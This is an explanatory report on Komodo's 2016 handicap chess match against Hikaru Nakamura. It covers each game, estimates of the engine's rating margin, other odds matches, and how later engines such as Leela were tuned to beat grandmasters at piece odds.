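# Komodo's 2016 odds match against Hikaru Nakamura

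## What were the terms of the match, and how did the four games go?

On 6 and 7 January 2016 the chess program Komodo beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2.5–1.5 in a four-game match on the website chess.com. A win counted one point and a draw half a point. Komodo gave Nakamura a different head start in each game, drew the first three and won the fourth, as Copeland records in *Man vs Machine Historical Archive*, chess.com's list of matches between humans and computers.

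Komodo is a chess engine, a program that searches the possible continuations of a position and picks a move. The search also produces an evaluation, an estimate in pawns of how far ahead one side is. An evaluation of 1.5 against Komodo means that, by its own estimate, it is behind by about a pawn and a half. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the average score between them.

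Odds, or a handicap, give the weaker player a head start. The stronger side may start without a pawn or a piece (material odds), or the weaker side may get extra moves at the opening. Paul Morphy, the best player in the world in the 1850s, beat amateurs after starting without a knight, a rook or even his queen, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016). By 2016, games on equal terms could no longer show how far ahead the engines were, because even the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, could expect to lose nearly all of them. In February 2014, Nakamura wrote that he had stopped playing computers because losing every game was "severely depressing", in an answer that the forum user BB+ copied into *Nakamura on computers*. That August he lost 3–1 to the engine Stockfish, with an older engine helping him in two of the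 games and a pawn's head start in the other two.

### The terms

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote Komodo, set out the conditions beforehand in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, a thread on the TalkChess forum. Each player had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move (45+15), slower than blitz but faster than a normal tournament game. They played at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. Eastern time on both days. The handicaps varied because, as Kaufman told chess.com's reporter, Doggers, in *Komodo vs Humanity*, "We are testing which odds are good and which aren't."

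Nakamura was rated 2787. According to Kaufman, he was fifth in the world at normal time limits and first at blitz, and he had played countless blitz games against computers. Chess.com's *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* (2016) gives Komodo's rating as 3368. Nakamura's rating came from games against people and Komodo's from games against engines, so the 581-point gap does not translate directly into an expected score. Three months earlier, Komodo was rated 3365 on a list that counts only games between the best versions of competing engines, according to chess.com's *Komodo Devours Lenderman; Hikaru Match Slated Jan* (2015).

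Komodo ran on 24 processor cores. The machine was probably the custom-built 24-core one, costing $6,000, that Kaufman had operated for the October 2015 match. A member writing as mjlef posted a log of the second game in the TalkChess thread, which lists the program as "Komodo 1539.00 64-bit" with 6,144 megabytes of memory. Chess.com later called it Komodo 9 in *Nakamura To Play Komodo In Man-vs-Machine Chess* (2018). Kaufman told another member of the thread that Komodo played with its "contempt" at 40. Contempt is a setting that steers an engine away from draws against a weaker opponent.

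Nakamura received a fee, which Kaufman could not disclose, and a bonus of $200 per draw and $600 per win. His three draws earned him $600, as Kaufman confirmed after the last game. Because a win paid three times as much as a draw, a player who cared only about the bonus would give up a certain draw for any win-or-lose attempt with more than a one-in-three chance of success, while one who cared only about the match score would need better than one in two. Kaufman expected Nakamura to fight regardless of the bonus and not settle for quick draws.

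Uri Blass, another member of the thread, objected that bonuses of this size could not pay for serious preparation. In normal chess a grandmaster relies on many memorised openings, most of which are useless once a pawn is missing. This affects Komodo much less, because it can usually find good opening moves by calculation. Blass thought Nakamura would have done better with six months to prepare and a thousand times the money. His point about the conditions is fair, but it is hard to say how much difference preparation would have made.

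Forum members predicted the result fairly accurately. Of the 19 people who voted in Kaufman's poll before the match, 13 expected Komodo to score 2.5 or 3 points, and nobody expected it to score less than 1.5.

| Game | Komodo's side | Handicap | Starting evaluation, in pawns against Komodo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Pawn and move: Komodo without the f7 pawn | about 1.5 | Draw, 54 moves |
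| 2 | White | Pawn: Komodo without the f2 pawn | 0.65 | Draw, 56 moves |
| 3 | White | Exchange: Komodo without the a1 rook, Nakamura without the b8 knight | 1.44 | Draw, 49 moves |
| 4 | Black | White's e4, d4 and Nf3 already played, White to move | more than game 2, less than games 1 and 3, in Kaufman's judgement | Komodo won, 58 moves |

Chess notation names each square by a letter for the column, from a to h, and a number for the row, counted from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight; a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture and three dots mark a move by Black, so 41...Nxd3 is Black's 41st move, a knight capturing on d3.

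### Game 1: pawn and move

The f7 pawn stands next to Black's king, and Kaufman calls it "the worst one to be missing". Without it, a White queen on h5 can check the king along the open diagonal. The handicap is traditionally called "pawn and move" because the weaker player also has White and so moves first.

Nakamura gave the check on move 4 and traded queens on move 6. In his notes for Chess Life magazine, which ChessBase reprints, Kaufman thought the trade was a poor choice for someone hoping to win, because it gave up any attack on Komodo's exposed king. He would have brought out a knight on move 3 instead. The game became sharp anyway. Komodo offered another pawn with 8...c5, which Kaufman believed surprised Nakamura. Kaufman considered 11.Bb5 Nakamura's only clear mistake, since 11.Na3 followed by Nc2 would have kept a safe advantage. By move 15 Komodo was three pawns behind, counting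 the missing f7 pawn, but had a strong attack in return.

On move 24 Nakamura could have headed for a draw by repetition, but he gave up a knight for some pawns instead. Kaufman called this decision practical, since Nakamura was probably confident of holding the endgame. After 41.Bd3 Komodo had a bishop, a knight and one pawn against a bishop and three pawns. It then played 41...Nxd3, trading its knight for Nakamura's bishop, which left it with a bishop and a pawn against three pawns.

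Komodo's evaluation was now 0.85 in its own favour, but the position was a fortress, where the side with more material cannot break through. Komodo could do nothing without giving up its only pawn, and the players agreed a draw on move 54. A member writing as Vinvin remarked that an international master would have recognised the draw after 30 seconds. Kaufman accepted the criticism of 41...Nxd3, although he thought White would probably have held the draw against other moves too. More generally, he attributed the error to engines choosing moves as if the opponent will find everything they find. The game prompted the Komodo team to work on fortresses.

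Engines still had this difficulty after Komodo 9. The Spectator describes an April 2025 game in which the engine Leela Chess Zero gave up its queen to build a fortress that a human could easily recognize but Stockfish could not. The game was drawn after 132 moves.

### Game 2: the f2 pawn

Komodo had White in the second game and started without its corresponding pawn. Moving first partly made up for the missing pawn, and the starting evaluation was only 0.65 against the engine.

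The log that mjlef posted shows how quickly this disappeared. Once Komodo began to calculate, on move 4, its evaluation never fell below −0.49. On move 7 Komodo's search predicted that Nakamura would recapture a pawn with his bishop. He exchanged bishops instead, 7...Bxf4 8.exf4, which put a White pawn back on the f-file, and the evaluation rose from −0.49 to −0.23. It reached 0.00 on move 23 and stayed there until the end. (ChessBase puts the change at move 29, but the log is the better evidence.)

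This game was eventful despite the long run of zeros. Komodo castled on the queenside and pushed its pawns at Nakamura's king. On move 34 Nakamura passed up a repetition and played on, as Kaufman had said he would. They reached an endgame with a rook each. Komodo's passed pawn (one with no enemy pawn left to stop it) got to d7, one square from becoming a queen. Nakamura had a pawn on a2, also one square from queening, and he used his rook to check the White king back and forth between c6 and d6. The position repeated and the game ended on move 56.

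### Game 3: the exchange

A rook is worth more than a knight, and chess players call the difference "the exchange". Komodo, again with White, started without its a1 rook. Nakamura started without his b8 knight and with his queenside rook moved to b8, so that neither side could castle on the queenside. Komodo evaluated the position as 1.44 against itself. According to Kaufman, Nakamura thought this handicap gave him his best chance of a win. However, no grandmaster had yet beaten Komodo at exchange odds in 11 attempts.

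Nakamura came closest to winning in this game. Kaufman criticises Komodo's play from the first move, preferring 1.e4 to 1.c4. A side that is down a rook for a knight has to avoid trading pieces, because most such endgames are lost, and avoiding trades loses time and gives up good squares. Komodo moved one knight five times in its first nine moves. By move 12 the evaluation was nearly two pawns in Nakamura's favour, and after 14.f4 Kaufman was "expecting a loss".

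Nakamura then played 14...a5 instead of capturing Komodo's f-pawn with his e-pawn, which Kaufman considered winning. Nakamura had probably overlooked that Komodo could now win back the exchange, which it did with a knight and a bishop, taking the rook on b8 on move 19. Material was then level, but Nakamura still had the better position, with a safer king and more active pieces. According to Kaufman, Nakamura could have kept a solid advantage with 20...Ng4 instead of 20...Rc8, or later with 27...Qd8 instead of 27...d4.

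Nakamura chose a direct attack. On move 30 he gave up a knight to bring his queen in on the kingside, and by move 33 it stood on h1, deep in Komodo's position. Kaufman thought Black would probably have won from there "against any human opponent". Komodo found 34.Nc2, gave back the knight, and reached an endgame with a queen and three pawns on each side. It then kept checking Nakamura's king, a tactic called perpetual check, and the position occurred for the third time on move 49.

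The first three games were draws. Nakamura had to defend in the first and had few chances to win the second, but in the third he had a winning position and failed to convert it.

### Game 4: extra moves

Both players started the last game with all their pieces. Nakamura had White and moved first, with pawns already on e4 and d4 and a knight on f3.

This handicap has two names. ChessBase calls it three free moves, counting the moves already made on the board. Kaufman calls it four-move odds because Nakamura also had White's ordinary first turn, and so made four moves in a row before Komodo's first reply. *The Showdown*, Love's report for the magazine Inverse, also describes it this way. Kaufman's count follows the older usage in "pawn and move", where "move" means only the right to move first. Two months later, a position with four moves already made was called "five moves" by the same convention,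 as Copeland explains in *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin*.

The format was new. Some people expected it to be easier for Nakamura than the material handicaps, while others expected it to be the hardest of the four. In Kaufman's thread, Graham Banks correctly predicted that the first three games would be draws, but wrongly predicted that Nakamura would win the last.

White's lead was mostly gone by move 15. Nakamura began with 1.c4, which took more space in the centre. Kaufman would have brought out another piece instead, while White was still ahead in development. He also found 9.Rac1 a little slow. Pushing the b-pawn to b4 on move 9 or move 11 would have kept a large space advantage. On move 13 Nakamura offered an exchange of bishops that, by Komodo's evaluation, helped Black. After 15...a5 Nakamura's remaining bishop was on the wrong colour of square for his pawns, and Kaufman saw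 little left of the handicap. Five moves later Kaufman saw no sign of it, and the position looked like an ordinary King's Indian, one of the standard openings for Black.

From there Nakamura was playing an engine on roughly equal terms. He could have kept the game level with 22.dxc6 but played 22.f3, and by move 29 Komodo had a knight on f4 that no White pawn could drive away. Kaufman thought Nakamura needed 37.Qg4, which would have left him a poor but defensible position. Nakamura played 37.Ne3 instead, and the queens came off on move 42. His 43.Rg3 then lost a pawn on worse terms than 43.Nd5 would have, and 49.Nxf5+ gave Komodo two connected passed pawns. He resigned after Komodo's 58th move.

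The forum member lucasart concluded that Nakamura got nothing from the opening and that the endgame destroyed him. Kaufman's notes support both points, though Nakamura was already worse when the endgame began.

Komodo's only win came in the only game without material odds, which might be more than chance. A player with an extra pawn keeps it until the opponent wins it back, and can trade pieces and head for an endgame. But a lead in development lasts only as long as the player keeps making threats, which depends on calculation, where engines are strongest.

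Kai Laskos, a member of the thread who ran experiments with handicaps, had tried to measure the difference between giving extra moves and giving an extra pawn. He used Komodo with a long time limit to stand for the machine and Komodo with a short one to stand for the human. The machine scored 87.6 per cent over 2,000 games from normal openings. Laskos then gave the "human" either extra moves or an extra pawn, which Komodo evaluates almost identically, at a little under one pawn. The extra moves reduced the machine's score to 74.2 per cent, and the extra pawn reduced it to 66.0 per cent. The moves were worth 155 Elo points and the pawn 223, or about 40 per cent more. By this measure, Laskos put the handicap in game 4 at about 0.7 pawns of material and called it the smallest of the match.

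His figure is rough, because the position he tested had a White pawn on f4 where Nakamura had one on d4, and because an engine playing quickly may not waste an initiative the way a person does. The 0.7 is also slightly larger than the 0.65 that ChessBase gives for game 2, so the two handicaps were about equal at best. By Kaufman's own ranking, the fourth handicap was smaller than the first and third, so its size, as well as its kind, could explain the loss.

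In March 2016 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, lost to Komodo by the same score as Nakamura, 2.5–1.5. He drew the three games in which he had material odds and lost the one in which he had extra moves, although he had practised for it. He told Copeland that the extra moves had been the hardest handicap to use "because the advantage can be fleeting".

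## How large a margin over the best humans does the result show?

In January 2016 Komodo was probably 400 to 600 Elo points stronger than Nakamura, but the four-game match was far too short to show it. The match is better evidence about the effect of the handicap. A head start of a little over one pawn brought Nakamura fairly close to an even score, and most of Komodo's other games against grandmasters are consistent with that.

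### From the score to rating points

The Elo formula turns a rating difference into an expected score. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 1/2, and a 400-point lead gives 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. The calculations below that apply this formula to the match are this report's own, not estimates published by Kaufman or chess.com.

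Komodo's listed rating was 581 points above Nakamura's. Since 10^(−581/400) is about 0.035, the Elo formula predicts a score of 97 per cent for Komodo in even games, or 3.9 points out of four. With the handicaps, Komodo scored 62.5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(0.625/0.375), or about 89 points. If the two ratings were comparable, the handicaps therefore reduced Komodo's lead by about 490 points.

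The formula also explains why odds games can measure a margin that even games cannot. Near the top of the scale, the expected score hardly changes as the lead grows. An engine 681 points ahead would have an expected score of 98 per cent instead of 97, a difference of 0.06 points over four games. Near the middle, a lead of 100 points raises the expected score from 50 to 64 per cent, or more than half a point over four games.

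However, Komodo's rating is not comparable with Nakamura's, because nothing ties the engine list to the human one. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine would leave all its predictions about games between engines unchanged. The engine scale may also be stretched. Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, mentioned evidence that games between engines overstate their rating differences by about 25 per cent. He therefore lowered his estimate for Rybka, a leading engine of the time that he worked on, from around 3200 to around 3100. The same correction would lower Komodo's 3368 to roughly 3230, about 440 points above Nakamura. After the match, Laskos put Komodo's performance at "somewhere around 3200", about 410 points above Nakamura.

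### What a pawn is worth

The margin can also be estimated without the engine list, by converting the handicaps directly into rating points. By Komodo's evaluation, they averaged 1.15 pawns, if the fourth counts as about 1.0, as Laskos estimated. Komodo's margin is then the value of 1.15 pawns in rating points, plus the 89 points by which it outperformed Nakamura despite the handicaps. But published estimates of a pawn's value in rating points differ by a factor of more than two.

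The lowest estimate comes from a later TalkChess thread, *Some handicap results and conclusions*, in which Kaufman proposed a ladder of handicaps in steps of about 200 points. Playing White without the c2 pawn is one step. This understates the value of a full pawn, because the engine still moves first. Playing Black without the c7 pawn is two steps.

Kaufman based the ladder partly on matches that Komodo played against itself, with roughly 400 games for each handicap. Playing without the f2 pawn weakened it by 390 points, without the exchange by 619, and without the f7 pawn by 668. He could roughly reproduce these figures by multiplying Komodo's evaluation of each starting position by 440.

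In another TalkChess thread, *Something Hikaru Said*, Laskos recalled simulations in which a pawn was worth about 300 points in ten-second games and 500 in 30-minute games. His experiment with a slow Komodo against a fast one had given 223 points.

| Price of one pawn, in Elo points | Where it comes from | Cost of 1.15 pawns | Komodo's margin over Nakamura |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Kaufman, c2 pawn | 230 | 319 |
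| 223 | Laskos, slow Komodo against fast Komodo | 256 | 345 |
| 300 | Laskos, ten-second games | 345 | 434 |
| 440 | Kaufman, Komodo against itself | 506 | 595 |
| 500 | Laskos, 30-minute games | 575 | 664 |

A material handicap is worth more rating points at longer thinking times because stronger players make fewer mistakes, so the side with less material gets fewer chances to recover. Laskos measured this by having Stockfish play without a knight. When the engine examined 10,000 positions per move, the knight was worth 538 points. At 160,000 positions per move, it was worth 984. The longer search made Stockfish 674 points stronger in normal chess, but only 228 points stronger without the knight.

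The rating value of a handicap therefore depends on the players. Values estimated from games between two equal engines are probably too high for this match, since Nakamura made more mistakes with his extra material than a second Komodo would have. The slow-against-fast experiment matched a stronger player against a weaker one, as this match did, but both players were Komodo, and an engine short of time makes different mistakes from a grandmaster. The estimates in the middle of the table look safest.

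Estimates disagree even for a single handicap. Kaufman's 2008 report valued pawn and move at 500 rating points and the exchange at 450, for an opponent rated 2700. *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) instead valued pawn and move at 450 and the exchange at 500. Both sets of estimates are well below what Komodo later lost by giving these handicaps in games against itself.

### How little four games prove

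Suppose that Komodo and Nakamura were exactly even at these odds, and that 75 per cent of their games were draws, as in the match. Each side then wins 12.5 per cent of the games. A four-game match can end 2–2 through four draws (31.6 per cent of the time), one win each and two draws (10.5 per cent), or two wins each (0.1 per cent). That makes 42 per cent. Komodo would win half of the remaining matches, or about 29 per cent of the total. (This is original arithmetic too.)

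A narrow Komodo victory would not be surprising even if the two were evenly matched at these odds. With the same share of draws as in this match, the standard error of a four-game score is 12.5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side of Komodo's 62.5 per cent score runs from 37.5 to 87.5 per cent. That corresponds to anything from Nakamura being 89 Elo points better at these odds to Komodo being 338 points better. Komodo would have had to keep up its score over 16 games for the result to be two standard errors above an even score.

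Nakamura and Komodo also played only one game at each handicap. Kaufman conceded afterwards that it was "far from clear" who would win a match played entirely at pawn and move, since the one game at those odds was a draw.

### The longer record

Kaufman had been running other odds matches since 2007, first with Rybka and then with Komodo. Doggers recounts that Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest at pawn odds in 2007, and Roman Dzindzichashvili at pawn and move. The table lists the later matches with known scores at particular odds, and the match that Komodo finished two days before it met Nakamura.

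| Date | Opponent and rating | Odds | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Vadim Milov, 2705 (against Rybka) | Milov had White, no other odds: 2 games | 1.5–0.5 |
| | | Pawn and move: 2 games | 0.5–1.5 |
| | | Exchange: 4 games | 1.5–2.5 |
| August 2015 | Petr Neuman, 2464 | c2 and f2 pawns: 5 games | 1–4 |
| | | Pawn and move: 1 game | 1–0 |
| August 2015 | Martin Petr, 2515 | a2 pawn and the b2, d2 or e2 pawn: 6 games | 4.5–1.5 |
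| September 2015 | Sergei Movsesian, 2658 | Pawn and move: 4 games | 3–1 |
| | | Exchange: 2 games | 1.5–0.5 |
| October 2015 | Alex Lenderman, 2623 | Pawn and move: 4 games | 3–1 |
| | | Exchange: 2 games | 2–0 |
| January 2016 | Victor Mikhalevski, 2528 | f7 pawn and two moves, exchange, or two pawns: 6 games | 5–1 |

Milov's 4.5–3.5 win was the first by a human in a match against Rybka, apart from one at knight odds. His exchange odds were more favourable than Nakamura's because he could castle queenside and Rybka could not. Kaufman later thought this was too large an advantage, so Nakamura's rook started on b8.

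Komodo in 2015 was harder to beat. Before the Nakamura match, Kaufman wrote that nobody had beaten it at any handicap smaller than two non-edge pawns, or the f7 pawn and three moves. After the Mikhalevski match, he counted 32 games at the smaller odds in which Komodo had not lost to a grandmaster. He told chess.com, in *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski*, that draws at these handicaps were "not so difficult" for grandmasters but wins were "incredibly difficult".

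An unbeaten run of 32 games is much stronger evidence than one four-game match. If grandmasters had a 9 per cent chance of winning each game, a run that long would happen about one time in twenty. The 11 games at exchange odds without a grandmaster win are weaker evidence, since by the same test their chance of winning each game could be as high as 24 per cent. Most of these opponents were also considerably weaker than Nakamura.

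The games at pawn and move allow a rough correction for this. Komodo scored seven points out of nine against Neuman, Movsesian and Lenderman, whose average rating, weighted by games, was 2621. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating 218 points above theirs, so Komodo without its f7 pawn played like a human rated about 2840. This would make it a slight favourite against Nakamura, expected to score about 57 per cent. Nine games leave an uncertainty of well over 100 points in each direction, so Kaufman's "far from clear" still holds.

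Neuman's match suggests a smaller margin. Adding Gersenson's 450 points for pawn and move to 2840 puts Komodo at about 3290 on the human scale. But Neuman beat Komodo 4–1 when it played without its c2 and f2 pawns. Even if two pawns are worth 700 points, the top of Gersenson's range, that score puts Komodo at only about 2920. Both estimates are for the same program within a period of about two months. Five games can mislead, but the result also has a chess explanation. After two draws, Neuman found that he could set up a solid pawn structure, trade pieces and win the endgames.

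The size of the handicap depends a good deal on which pawns are missing. Petr, rated slightly higher than Neuman, also had two extra pawns but did not win a game. His opponent's missing pawns always included the a-pawn, which stands at the edge of the board and does little to protect the king. *Two Pawn Handicap*, a 2015 TalkChess thread, gives estimates of 440 rating points for the a2 and b2 pawns and 560 for a2 and c2. In later games against itself, Komodo performed 831 points worse without c2 and f2.

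### The break-even handicap against Carlsen

Kaufman estimated in *Something Hikaru Said* that Carlsen would score evenly against Komodo in a serious match if Komodo gave him a handicap of 1 to 1.5 pawns. He measured the handicap by Komodo's evaluation after a long search, and used 1.25 pawns as a working figure.

The Nakamura match is consistent with Kaufman's figure, since all three games with material odds were draws and their average handicap was 1.2 pawns. This is weak confirmation, because the figure was Kaufman's judgement based on Komodo's record, not a separate measurement. The figure is still more useful than a rating difference for saying how far ahead Komodo was, because it needs no conversion between human and engine ratings and a match at 1.25 pawns could test it directly.

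### Objections to the conditions

Blass's complaint about the small prize and the lack of preparation is the most serious. He thought a top player who memorised 100,000 lines of opening play without the f7 pawn might never lose a match at those odds. Another forum member replied that the human already starts with a large advantage in the opening, so even a million dollars per win would not make Komodo easy to beat. Laskos wrote that memorised openings probably matter more when the f7 pawn is missing, but not overwhelmingly so, and that they might decide the match at odds of c2 and f2.

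Kaufman's experience supports Blass on pawn and move. In 2008 he wrote that Black has only a few playable replies to 1.e4 without the f7 pawn, and that a well-prepared grandmaster would be difficult for Rybka. During the Nakamura match Kaufman thought that his opponent had "wasted much of his handicap" in the first opening, and Gersenson recalled him saying much the same about Movsesian. Preparation could prevent this kind of waste. Movsesian had answered that he was aiming for the kind of position he wanted to play against a machine. The prize probably mattered less than the preparation it might have paid for, since even Blass assumed that Nakamura did his best during the games.

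The time limit also favoured Komodo. Blass placed 45+15 between rapid and standard chess, and Movsesian had trouble with his clock in almost every game at that speed. Laskos thought Nakamura would "definitely" have done better with normal tournament time, even if Komodo's time had stayed the same, although one or two games might not have shown it. Kaufman agreed doubling the time would favour the human. Laskos estimated that an engine would need another 400 to 600 points on the engine list to beat the world champion reliably at pawn and move with normal tournament time. The margin from this match therefore applies to 45+15 and would be smaller in classical chess.

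The match also tested only one player, and Nakamura's rating may not reflect his skill at odds chess. Blass pointed out that winning from a better position is a different ability from getting one. He suggested searching human games to see who does best when about a pawn ahead, but nobody in the thread did this. When Kaufman announced the match, he wrote that "probably only Carlsen" would have better chances against Komodo than Nakamura. That is a reasonable case for choosing Nakamura, but it does not show how the rest of the top ten would have done.

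Finally, the match could show only so much because Komodo's own team had a large part in choosing the odds. Komodo had a good record with three of the four types used. It had lost badly with its c2 and f2 pawns missing, and nobody offered Nakamura that handicap. Even so, the chosen odds were not obviously safe for Komodo. In 2008 Kaufman had considered pawn and move too generous for an elite grandmaster at a standard time limit. He admitted to being "a bit worried" before the third game, in which Nakamura reached a winning position. Chess.com also influenced the choice by asking for a fixed starting position in the four-move game.

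## How much larger a handicap have engines overcome since?

In blitz, engines now beat the best players in the world despite starting without a knight or a rook. Slow games are harder for the engine, and nobody has yet tested one against a top player in slow games at these odds. Even so, engines have already overcome larger handicaps in slow games than some chess programmers and forum members thought possible in January 2016.

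### The forecasts of January 2016

Nakamura made the boldest forecast. When members of the chess.com chat speculated about how soon an engine could give a grandmaster a whole piece, he said it would never happen. Robert Maddox reported the remark in the opening post of the TalkChess thread *Something Hikaru Said*, paraphrasing it as a claim that piece odds "will now and forever favor the GM". That wording allows the grandmaster to lose some games, as long as he scores more than half, and doesn't specify a time control. A member called Dirt thought Nakamura would probably already lose with one minute on the clock, but never with two hours. Laskos agreed with Nakamura, but was referring only to two-hour games.

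Kaufman tried to calculate the limit in the same thread. He assumed that the break-even handicap is proportional to the difference between the two players' error rates. He guessed that Komodo made 0.4 times as much error as Carlsen, so the difference was 0.6 of Carlsen's rate, and he matched this to his working figure of 1.25 pawns. A perfect engine would make no errors, so the difference would grow to the whole of Carlsen's rate and the handicap would grow with it:

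1.25 / (1 − 0.4) = 2.08 pawns

Kaufman valued a knight at roughly 3.5 pawns. For Komodo to overcome a handicap that large, its error rate would have to be about 0.64 times Carlsen's, which Kaufman found implausible.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty and posts as bob, called the 0.4 "a magic number with zero evidence to support it" and asked what would happen with 0.75 or 0.99. The formula then gives 5 pawns or 125, the latter about three times the value of a full set of pieces, so the result depends almost entirely on the guess. Kaufman had suggested measuring the ratio by having a much slower Stockfish grade the moves of Komodo and of an engine about as strong as Carlsen, which he called "a big project".

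Laskos reached a similar limit with a different method. Each doubling of an engine's thinking time adds fewer Elo points than the one before. He fitted a curve to these shrinking gains and added them up over infinitely many doublings, which put perfect play 1,000 to 1,200 points above Komodo. He thought this would be worth not much more than one extra pawn of handicap, because added strength helps less when the engine starts far behind. In his view, a perfect engine could give a top grandmaster at most the f7 and c7 pawns. Hyatt objected that engines had also improved in sudden jumps, when programmers found new search methods, and that no curve had predicted those.

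A member writing as syzygy argued that better play could hardly help. Komodo had performed slightly below 2000 in twelve official knight-odds games at 45+15, so Kaufman expected a 2500-rated grandmaster to score about 95 per cent against it. If the grandmaster wins nine games in ten without ever giving up a winning position, even a perfect engine would lose those nine, and Komodo already punishes nearly every mistake in the tenth. Syzygy calculated that perfect play would lower the grandmaster's score by a few thousandths of a percentage point. He thought a special mode that set traps for humans would help more than making the engine a million times faster, but would not bring its score near 50 per cent.

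Blass's forecast was the easiest to test. He wrote that no computer playing without its b1 knight would ever reach a rating of 2400 against humans at a 90+30 time control, and he doubted that one could reach 2200.

Kaufman's formula treats the human's error rate as fixed. Blass and Hyatt disagreed about this assumption, though neither applied the argument to Kaufman's formula. Blass said that a strong opponent steers the game into positions where mistakes are easier to make. Hyatt said that a player makes mistakes at the same rate against anyone, and that strong opponents only notice more of them. If an engine no better than Komodo could make Carlsen err twice as much, the formula would give a handicap of 3.3 pawns, which is nearly a knight and more than Kaufman's limit for perfect play.

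### Two matches in 2020

The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against Komodo at knight odds in 2020 and won 5–1. Smerdon recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that three-quarters of those who answered a survey before the match predicted a resounding win for the engine. He lost the first game after giving back the extra piece in the opening. From then on he traded pieces whenever he could, even if it meant losing a pawn or two.

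Kaufman adjusted the engine overnight to avoid the French Defence, which had suited Smerdon. Smerdon switched to the Stonewall Dutch, in which Black blocks the centre with pawns, leaving few tactics for an engine to find. The usual drawback is a bishop stuck behind its own pawns, but Smerdon did not mind because his "bad bishop would be an extra bishop".

That November, Komodo's successor Dragon gave Nakamura two pawns and beat him 6.5–1.5. Nakamura drew the first three games and lost the other five. Dragon had White, and Kaufman thought this made a large difference. Dragon had come out only slightly ahead against a much weaker player when it had Black and was missing the same pawns, so Kaufman expected it to "lose badly" to Nakamura under those conditions. Blass pointed out that Nakamura was talking to viewers during the games.

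In *Dragon versus Nakamura*, the thread about that match, Kaufman (2020) made a new forecast that no engine would ever beat a top player in a rapid series at rook odds. He was answering a member called Milos, who thought it would be fairly simple to write a search that chose slightly inferior moves if most of the replies to them were mistakes. Milos believed such an engine would easily beat the best human at rook odds. Kaufman disagreed but liked a version of the idea, in which the engine looks for moves that offer many plausible replies, most of which turn out to be mistakes when searched more deeply.

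### Why ordinary engines play odds games badly

An ordinary engine scores each of its moves by the opponent's best reply. This works well when the game is level. But when the engine is a knight down, every move loses against best play, so it picks the one that leaves it least far behind. The score is the same whether the opponent has one winning reply or twenty. The usual search method, called alpha-beta, stops examining a move once it finds one reply that refutes it, so it doesn't count the others. Komodo's 41...Nxd3 in its first game with Nakamura also relied on the assumption that the opponent would find the best reply.

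In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) defended a king move that allowed a forced checkmate. Black was losing, and the alternative was to give up a rook. Ordinary scoring rates the king move as worse, because nothing is worse than checkmate. Kaufman considered it the better practical chance because even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice that began the checkmate, while anyone can win with an extra rook.

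Dragon partly achieved this by using Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many continuations instead of relying on one. Its developers suspected that the averaging favoured positions where the opponent had few good moves, but they had not played enough games to prove it.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, went further. In March 2024, it lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds, using a regular network with a contempt setting. Its developers then retrained the network on knight-odds games between that version and an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new network learned what tends to work against people from a losing position.

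*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) found that more search improved Leela's play in odds games only up to a point, and then made it worse. Leela's search explores a tree of moves one visit at a time, giving more visits to moves that have turned out well for the side playing them. As the visits add up, the search concentrates on the opponent's best replies, until it assumes a nearly perfect opponent and rates its own traps as worthless. The developers therefore capped the search at about 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

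Search-contempt changes only the opponent's side of the tree. It searches each of the opponent's positions normally for a set number of visits, then keeps choosing replies in the proportions reached by that point. Suppose the proportions freeze after ten visits, seven to a natural capture and three to a quiet move that refutes the engine's trap. However deep the search goes, the simulated opponent will still capture 70 per cent of the time. Extra search therefore improves the engine's own moves but doesn't correct the simulated opponent's shallow mistakes.

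Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Search-contempt added about 150 Elo points against humans online. This figure is more relevant here than those in the table, which come from games against a single opponent.

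Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the approach to playing paper against someone who always throws rock. Paper wins, but a better opponent could punish it. Leela retreats its knights to avoid trades and sets up strange pawn structures that few humans have played against. Avoiding trades when behind in material is sound against anyone, though. Kaufman's example is that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four.

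### Results at different speeds

The table lists results of the odds-trained versions of Leela, from the fastest games to the slowest.

| Time limit | Date | Opponent | Odds | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+1 | March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 14–20 |
| 3+2 | December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 8–2 |
| 3+2 | January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 8.5–0.5 |
| 3+2 | May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 14–2 |
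| 3+2 | Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 9.5–4.5 |
| Slower than 3+2 | December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 1.5–2.5 |
| 15+10 | 2024 | Alex Lenderman | Knight | 15–3 |
| 20+5 | 2024 | Unnamed Israeli grandmaster | Knight | 5.5–4.5 |
| 60+30 | January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 3.5–4.5 |
| 90+30 | November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Rook | 22–9 |
| 90+30 | November 2025 | Two players, rated 2463 and 2081 | Knight | 2–0 |

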